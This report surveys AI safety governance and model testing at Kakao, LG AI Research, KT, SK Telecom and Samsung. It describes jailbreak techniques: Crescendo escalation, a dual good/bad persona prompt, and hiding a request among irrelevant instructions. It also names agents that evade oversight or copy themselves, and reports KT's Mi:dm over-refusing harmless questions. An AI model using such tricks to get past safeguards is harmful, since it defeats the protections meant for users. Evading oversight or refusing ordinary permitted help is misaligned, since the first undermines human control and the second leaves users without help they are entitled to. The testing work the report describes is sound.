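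On 18 August 2026 Kakao published AssurAI results for two small models, Kanana-2-1.3B-Instruct and Kanana-2-3B-Instruct. The numbers in the names give their size in billions of parameters. Kakao compared them with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models of similar size and grouped the categories into five areas: social risk, sexual content and child protection, crime, violence, and infringement of rights. An AI model graded the answers against fixed criteria. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* gives these overall scores:

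| Size of the Kakao model | Kanana-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Kanana-2 came first in both groups, narrowly ahead of Gemma. A gap of 0.02 could easily come from the grading model or the choice of questions. The coverage doesn't explain the scale, so 0.70 may not mean that 70% of the answers were safe. Kakao helped write the test, ran it on its own platform and chose the competitors.

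Kakao released both models on 28 July, three weeks before it published the scores, so users who downloaded them in July did not have the results. Kim Kyung-hoon described the exercise as checking open-source models in advance and promised to make such checks "a core step in the AI model release process".

Kakao has an agreement with the Korea AI Safety Institute and says it continues to evaluate services and technology with the institute to make the results more reliable. This partly addresses the problem of a company evaluating its own work, because the institute's staff can question Kakao's methods and try attacks that Kakao's testers missed. But the results stay confidential, so the public learns only that a second group took part in the evaluation.

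### Who speaks for ethics at LG AI Research

LG AI Research published its ethics principles on 24 August 2022, when Bae Kyung-hoon headed the lab. Bae left in 2025 to become science minister, in charge of the ministry responsible for the AI Basic Act. Lee Hong-lak and Lim Woo-hyung now run the lab together. Both appeared as co-heads at an LG event on 14 September 2026, according to 강 (2026), *대담 나누는 이홍락·조지 카메론*, and 장 (2026), *임우형 LG AI연구원장 "AI 경쟁, 성능만으론 안돼…전문가 AI로 승부수*.

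The titles given here for the two policy figures date from 2025. LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) lists Kim Yoo-chul, spelled Youchul Kim in English, as head of strategy at several events that year and Kim Myoung-shin as principal policy officer at a UNESCO forum in June. Both may have changed jobs since. LG announced new executives on 19 November 2026, but the changes at the lab highlighted in *LG AI연구원, 엑사원·피지컬 AI 전문가 임원 발탁…인재 확보전 대응* (장, 2026) concern researchers and personnel management.

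The lab's organisation chart shows what each AI ethics and safety body does, but not who serves on it. An AI Ethics Committee of internal executives makes the final decisions. The AI Ethics Office runs impact assessments, policy and training. An AI Safety Task Force, set up in 2025, brings ethics staff together with the people who build the models and services. Ethics officers from LG's main affiliates also meet every quarter.

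### LG's impact assessment of research projects

LG's five principles are humanity, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency. Since 2024 the lab has applied them through an ethical impact assessment of all its AI projects. A project cannot move to its next stage in the lab's management system until its team completes the assessment.

It has five stages:

1. The team describes the project and its overall level of risk.
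2. It turns possible problems into specific scenarios.
3. It chooses measures against them.
4. It ranks each measure from P0 (highest priority) to P3 (optional) and assigns a person and a deadline.
5. At the end of the project, LG checks whether the team carried out the measures.

For example, a model that turns everyday questions into database queries may fail on other kinds of database if its training data comes from only a few. LG's researchers addressed this kind of problem by adding database structures from other fields, questions from real use and queries in several formats.

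In 2025 the lab assessed about 60 projects and found 219 potential risks. Data problems made up 60% of them, system problems 18%, model problems 13% and problems concerning users or other affected people about 9%. The share of all risks involving unclear division of responsibility rose from 8% to 14%, which LG attributes to more projects with outside partners.

Teams carried out 82% of the measures, up from 81% in 2024. That corresponds to 180 of the 219 risks and leaves 39 open. LG says some projects were postponed and it carried other measures over into later work. It does not give the priority of the open risks, which matters because even a few marked P0 would be much more worrying than 39 optional improvements.

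Copyright is one of the more common data risks. LG built an AI agent, EXAONE Nexus, to trace where training data comes from. Of 2,852 datasets whose licences appeared to allow commercial use, Nexus classified only 605 as usable for training commercial AI. Lawyers still make the final decision. The Nexus result is the most concrete finding in the accountability report, and it would be useful to any developer that relies on a dataset's stated licence.

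LG plans to reorganise the assessment in 2026 around the level of risk or impact, to bring it closer to the AI Basic Act and the EU's AI law.

### How LG tests EXAONE

LG sorts AI risks into a list called K-AUT, which has 226 categories. Each category has five criteria, and an answer that violates any of them counts as inappropriate. Internal and external testers attack the models using this list. In one technique, Crescendo, they start with harmless questions and move gradually towards a dangerous one. LG then uses the weaknesses they find to train the models to refuse or answer safely.

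To measure the result, the lab wrote KGC-SAFETY, a test of 2,260 items, ten per category. It published scores for K-EXAONE, the 236-billion-parameter model whose technical report came out in January 2026, and for three other open-weight models.

| Area (number of categories) | K-EXAONE | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal human values (55) | 97.5 | 94.6 | 76.0 | 71.1 |
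| Social safety (75) | 96.9 | 96.9 | 77.5 | 70.1 |
| Korean sensitivity (60) | 94.3 | 86.3 | 71.0 | 63.5 |
| Future risk (36) | 95.0 | 90.3 | 62.5 | 54.7 |
| Total | 96.1 | 92.5 | 73.0 | 66.2 |

LG's previous model, EXAONE 4.0 32B, scored 58.0 in total. An improvement of 38 points in about six months is strong evidence that safety training changed how the model answers this kind of question. It is weaker evidence of how the model would handle attacks LG has not thought of, because the same list guided both the training and the test. LG also wrote the test questions itself, though it presents the test as "independent validation".

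The total also doesn't distinguish serious failures from minor ones. It matches a simple average over all the items, so mocking folk beliefs lowers it as much as explaining how to make a toxic substance. K-EXAONE failed about 90 items, but LG's published scores don't show which ones. LG doesn't state a minimum score for releasing a model.

Some of the Korean categories are political, including one-sided belittlement of the alliance with the United States and calls to end it as the only viable option. A Korean company has good reason to test how its model handles such subjects, but a high score in these categories reflects LG's view of balanced political speech as well as safety in the narrower sense.

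Anyone can download and modify the EXAONE models. LG counted more than 8.8 million downloads and over 300 derivative models by December 2025. LG's scores apply to the version it released, and further training by others can weaken the safeguards.

### Work with UNESCO and the IEEE

UNESCO chose LG AI Research in November 2023 as its first Korean partner for putting AI ethics into practice, according to LG (2024). Their main project is the online ethics course from their Seoul summit agreement. The course is free and aimed at AI professionals and policymakers. It has ten modules, including one on safety and security, and draws on more than 120 cases from 37 countries. LG AI Research's *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* gives May 2026 as the planned date for the course's worldwide release.

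The course may well improve practice elsewhere, but it gives UNESCO no power to inspect LG's models. LG's work with the IEEE, an engineering association, comes closer to outside scrutiny. In September 2025 the home hub LG ThinQ On became the first AI product to receive the IEEE's ethics certificate, which covers accountability, privacy, transparency and bias. LG AI Research assessed its sister company's product, and the IEEE then checked the assessment in three stages.

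### What the leaders have said about loss of control

Kakao's leaders talk about control over a particular service. Kim Se-woong said in October 2026 that human judgment and responsibility must be clear as AI becomes more autonomous. Ha said that users must be able to understand what an AI does, make choices about it and step in when necessary. Kim Kyung-hoon's concern about delegated authority is the most technical version of the same idea.

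These statements address more than offensive or false answers, because an agent that ignores its limits is a small-scale control problem. That problem is much less serious than loss of control as ASF Beta uses the term. A tool that catches an unauthorised payment could still help against larger failures, because in both cases a system acts outside the limits people have set.

Statements by LG AI Research's leaders are mainly about access and fairness. In their message of 19 February 2026, Lee Hong-lak and Lim Woo-hyung warned that AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, which could leave others technologically dependent on a few early movers. Kim Yoo-chul told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "AI ethics is harder to practice than to declare." Lim's remarks in September 2026 were about competition and the practical value of AI. None of these statements addresses loss of control.

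LG AI Research's list of future risks includes AI agents that collude, evade human oversight, exceed their authority or copy themselves without permission, so LG is testing for risks that its leaders rarely discuss in public. But its KGC-SAFETY test consists of questions and conversations, so it measures what K-EXAONE writes about evading oversight. To find out whether the model would try to do so, LG would have to give it tools and a task and observe its behavior.

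## Who leads AI governance at SK Telecom, KT and Samsung?

Bae Soon-min was KT's chief responsible AI officer in late summer 2025, but no public source appears to confirm that she still held the post in 2026. Choi Jung-kyu heads KT's AI research institute as of 4 December 2026. The leads at SK Telecom and Samsung are not named here, but the posts may be filled and the names may be public.

KT has published the most technical detail of the three companies. It has released a list of AI risks, the tests it runs, its own model's scores and a filter that other developers can download.

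### Who is in charge at KT

KT founded its Responsible AI Center in April 2024. Bae, who has a doctorate from MIT, described the center's work in *Advancing Responsible AI*, an interview with GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. The interview is undated, but Bae gave training figures for August 2025 and referred to October as upcoming. She was also director of KT's AI Future Lab at the time.

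Park Yoon-young took over as KT's chief executive in March 2026, and the company replaced all heads of "CEO-level units", according to The Star's *KT Corp names B2B veteran as new CEO, signals shift to AI* (2026). Park's first reorganisation separated AI research from IT and put it in a new AX (AI transformation) Future Technology Institute. 박 (2026) reported in *KT 'AX' 사업조직 전면 개편..."필사즉생 필생즉사"* that Choi, who previously led the AI agent group at LG AI Research, joined in March to run the institute and was promoted in December.

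The institute has three labs, for frontier AI, AI agents and data. 박's article mentions neither the Responsible AI Center nor Bae, but it is mainly about the units that sell AI to customers, so the omission is only weak evidence that KT closed the center. The center's name still appears on a technical report that KT revised on 19 March 2026, but it may be there only because the center wrote the original.

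Park Wan-jin, the executive in charge of technology strategy at Choi's institute, spoke for KT on responsible AI at two United Nations events in Geneva in July 2026. Park may have taken over some of Bae's work, but *KT, UN·ITU 주관 행사서 책임감 있는 AI 논의* (박, 2026) does not identify Park as head of the center.

### How KT decides on a release

KT (2025) describes the reporting line in its annual environmental, social and governance (ESG) report. The chief responsible AI officer oversees a policy team and a technology team. An internal committee and an outside committee of members from universities and industry review the work and give advice. The center reports important matters to the board's ESG committee.

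Every KT AI product goes through the same process. KT applies its safety policies to Genie TV's AI agent, which helps viewers find programmes. Under the process Bae described, the product team names its own responsible AI officer and assesses who could be harmed. It might find that the agent could suggest adult films to a child. Testers then try to make the agent do this, and the team adds safeguards if the risk is high. Management reviews the remaining risks and decides whether to launch. The team repeats the impact assessment if viewers later use the agent in unexpected ways or KT changes the system.

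Top executives take part in these decisions through what Bae called the Deployment Safety Board. These executives, who are also responsible for the company's sales, therefore have to look at the risks before a launch. In a Blueprint series article on KT, GSMA credits the chief responsible AI officer with "genuine operational authority" but describes the role as coordinating and guiding AI projects. Neither GSMA nor KT mentions a power to veto a release.

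KT rated itself at the top level of GSMA's four-level scale for responsible AI on ethical principles, executive leadership and regulatory alignment, and at the third level on risk strategy. Asked what was missing, Bae said that KT had measures against the risks it had defined but still had to show that they worked in varied situations over time. Her frank answer makes the top ratings less impressive, since the lower rating is for the part that matters most for safety.

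Bae said that KT had trained over 5,300 employees in AI ethics by August 2025. In May, 2,665 people had completed one of KT's two general courses and 2,628 had completed the other, for a total of 5,293 completions. If Bae added the two courses together, the number of people trained could be much lower, because some may have taken both. She expected the training to become compulsory for all employees that October.

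Outside firms that help KT develop or run AI must sign a pledge to follow its principles as part of their contracts. KT also offers them training.

### Five principles and eleven kinds of risk

KT's Responsible AI Center published its *Responsible AI Technical Report* in September 2025. The report begins by saying that organisations often see responsible AI as "optional or secondary". Even those with a framework may treat it as a recommendation, and some put it aside to improve performance or meet a deadline. The remark is about the field in general, but KT built its compulsory reviews to deal with this problem.

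The company's five principles form the acronym ASTRI:

- Accountability: consider the effects of AI and take responsibility for them.
- Sustainability: take environmental, social and economic factors into account.
- Transparency: manage the whole process openly, from collecting data to using the model.
- Reliability: make AI work as designed and respond safely in unexpected situations.
- Inclusivity: reduce bias and share the benefits of AI with everyone.

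These are too general to test a model against, so the center also wrote a list of risks. It drew on the policies of governments and companies, including OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks, and adapted them to Korea.

| Area | Categories |
|---|---|
| Content safety | Violence; sexual content; self-harm; hate and unfairness |
| Social and economic risks | Political and religious neutrality; anthropomorphism; sensitive uses |
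| Legal risks and risks to rights | Privacy; illegal or unethical conduct; copyright; weaponization |

Anthropomorphism here means an AI claiming to have feelings, consciousness or human rights. Sensitive uses are specialist advice that could strongly influence a user's decision. Weaponization covers firearms, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

KT grades each answer from 0 (safe) to 3 (most harmful). Anything above 0 counts as unsafe.

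KT's eleven risk categories all concern what a model writes, so they miss harm an agent does through its actions. They also omit AI that evades human oversight, which LG AI Research includes in its own list. KT puts weapons on the same scale as the other risks and sets no threshold at which it would stop developing a model. It never promised to set one, because it signed only the Seoul AI Business Pledge.

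### How KT tests its models

KT uses three kinds of tests. In the first, a model answers Korean prompts that the center wrote with the help of a language model. Some ask for harmful material. Others are harmless questions on the same subjects, which show whether the model refuses too much. They are needed because a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful prompts.

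Several people grade each answer independently. KT measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when graders agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. If kappa is below 0.75, KT has the answers graded again. Two language models then grade them, and KT's specialists make a final review. This procedure is more careful than Kakao's, which used a single AI grader for its published Kanana-2 scores.

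The second kind of test uses two public Korean benchmarks. In one, models choose the best reply to a potentially harmful question. The other, KoBBQ, measures social bias.

For the third, KT attacks the model with about 30,000 prompts, 95% of them in Korean. The center started with plain harmful requests and rewrote them using 38 known tricks for getting around safeguards. One is to ask the model to answer first as a good version of itself and then as a bad version that ignores the law. Another is to add a long list of irrelevant instructions to hide the real request. About 5,000 of the attacks span several messages. An AI grader decides which attacks succeeded.

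### What the tests found

The center tested KT's Mi:dm 2.0 Base, which has 11.5 billion parameters, against two versions of LG's EXAONE 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. All figures are percentages. Higher is better except in the last row.

| Test | Mi:dm 2.0 Base | EXAONE 3.5 32B | EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful prompts | 92.4 | 88.6 | 81.5 | 73.5 |
| Harmless questions answered properly | 86.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
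| Public benchmark on harmful questions | 83.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
| KoBBQ (social bias) | 81.4 | 90.0 | 79.7 | 49.3 |
| Successful attacks | 36.7 | 40.2 | 49.2 | 41.8 |

Mi:dm gave safe answers most often and resisted attacks best, but KT wrote both tests. On the two public benchmarks, Mi:dm came second to the larger EXAONE model but beat the smaller EXAONE and Llama, which is good evidence that its safety is at least competitive for its size.

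Mi:dm was also overly cautious. On violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate, it handled 97.7% of harmful prompts safely but properly answered only 78.7% of harmless ones. Someone asking how to support a friend who self-harms might get a refusal. KT describes this as a natural trade-off, but the larger EXAONE model gave safe answers to 92.8% of the harmful prompts in this area without refusing any harmless question.

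The attack results are the most worrying. More than one in three attacks on Mi:dm worked, although KT calls its performance "exceptional". If the center ran the whole set, Mi:dm gave about 11,000 harmful answers. The attack success rate rose to 46.9% for social and economic risks, where Llama did slightly better. The tests covered only the models, and a service can add filters around them. But the results show that KT could not safely rely on the model's training alone.

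KT also disputes how one of the public benchmarks scores answers. The benchmark offers five replies to each question and counts only the last two as correct. KT argues that the third, which rejects a prejudice or stays neutral, is not unsafe either. Counting it as correct raises Mi:dm's score from 83.6% to 97.6%. The argument is reasonable, but the center gives no recalculated figures for the other three models, which would presumably also gain.

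The report sets no minimum score a model must reach before release. The models are also old. LG has since replaced the EXAONE versions in the table with K-EXAONE, so the table is little help in judging which Korean company has the safest model today.

### SafetyGuard, the filter around the model

SafetyGuard is KT's second line of defence. Its Prompt Guard checks what the user types and blocks attempts to override the model's instructions, while its Content Guard checks the model's answer.

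The center built the main version of Content Guard by arithmetic on existing models. Meta offers both a general model, Llama 3.1, and Llama Guard 3, a version trained to recognise harmful text. Subtracting the weights of the first from those of the second leaves roughly what the safety training added. KT then added this difference to a Llama model that another company, NCSOFT, had trained further on Korean:

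Korean guard = Korean model + (Llama Guard 3 − Llama 3.1)

The result can recognise harmful text in Korean without the cost of training a filter from nothing.

A chatbot shows its answer while still writing it, so a filter that checks only finished answers acts too late. KT trained the guard on partial answers, cut every 100 characters. A 400-character answer becomes four examples, containing the first 100, 200, 300 and 400 characters. The guard replies with a single word, safe or unsafe, which keeps the delay short. One weakness is that each fragment takes the label of the complete answer, so if a harmful answer opens with a harmless sentence, the guard learns to treat that sentence as unsafe.

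KT compared the guard with Llama Guard 3 and Kakao's Kanana Safeguard using F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful answers that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Filter | KT's test, full answers | KT's test, while writing | Public test, full answers | Public test, while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT's guard | 98.38 | 98.36 | 97.75 | 97.79 |
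| KT's guard without training on fragments | 91.62 | 92.52 | 94.80 | 94.72 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.05 | 85.64 | 83.29 | 86.45 |
| Kanana Safeguard | 93.45 | 90.38 | 80.20 | 73.94 |

The 29,146-item public test is the better evidence because KT did not write it. KT's guard leads on that test by more than 11 points, and its score does not drop when it judges unfinished answers.

Half the items in both tests are harmful, however, while real users mostly ask harmless questions. If one answer in a thousand were harmful and the guard wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, it would block about 20 good answers for every bad one it caught. Results from a live service would show how often this happens.

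A smaller version of Content Guard estimates how harmful an answer is, from 0 to 3, for each of the four content-safety categories. A service for children could block everything above 0, and one for adults could allow more.

KT has released the main guard for anyone to use and offers it in its K studio product. The center acknowledges that its methods deal mainly with text. It plans to cover images and video, and to develop tests for fields such as law and finance.

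### What KT's leaders have said about AI risk

In the 2025 interview, Bae argued that responsible AI "isn't a brake on innovation" and helps a company grow because customers trust its products. She also said that many people may not know that safety and ethics should come before development speed. This second point demands more of a company, which will sometimes have to launch late to put safety first.

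In July 2026, Park Wan-jin said that when AI agents act for people, protecting human rights and building digital trust matter as much as the speed of innovation. KT proposed three requirements: identity (whose agent it is), consent (what the person has allowed it to do) and verifiability (whether anyone can prove this). An agent that cancels a phone contract, for example, would have to show that it belongs to the customer and has permission to cancel.

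This would help against fraud and agents that exceed their authority, a problem Kakao also wants to solve. It would help less with an agent that has permission and uses it badly. KT also has a commercial interest because it wants to supply the "neutral" infrastructure for such checks. Neither Bae's interview nor Park's remarks cover loss of control in the severe sense that Naver used in 2024.

### SK Telecom and Samsung

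SK Telecom calls its AI governance principles "T.H.E. AI", for telco, humanity and ethics. Like KT, the company joined only the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Its A.X models have probably had some outside scrutiny through the Korea AI Safety Institute's confidential evaluations for the national foundation model project.

Samsung Electronics bases its AI ethics principles on fairness, transparency and accountability. It has a heavier obligation than KT or SK Telecom because it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Its on-device framework, which METR lists, may meet those commitments.

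Concentrating on devices makes some sense. Samsung sells phones and appliances in huge numbers, and a model that fits in a phone's memory is much smaller than the most capable systems, so it is less likely to give expert help with a biological weapon. But the most capable models run on servers, and a framework confined to devices would not cover them, whether Samsung built them for its own staff or bought them from another company to power features on its phones.
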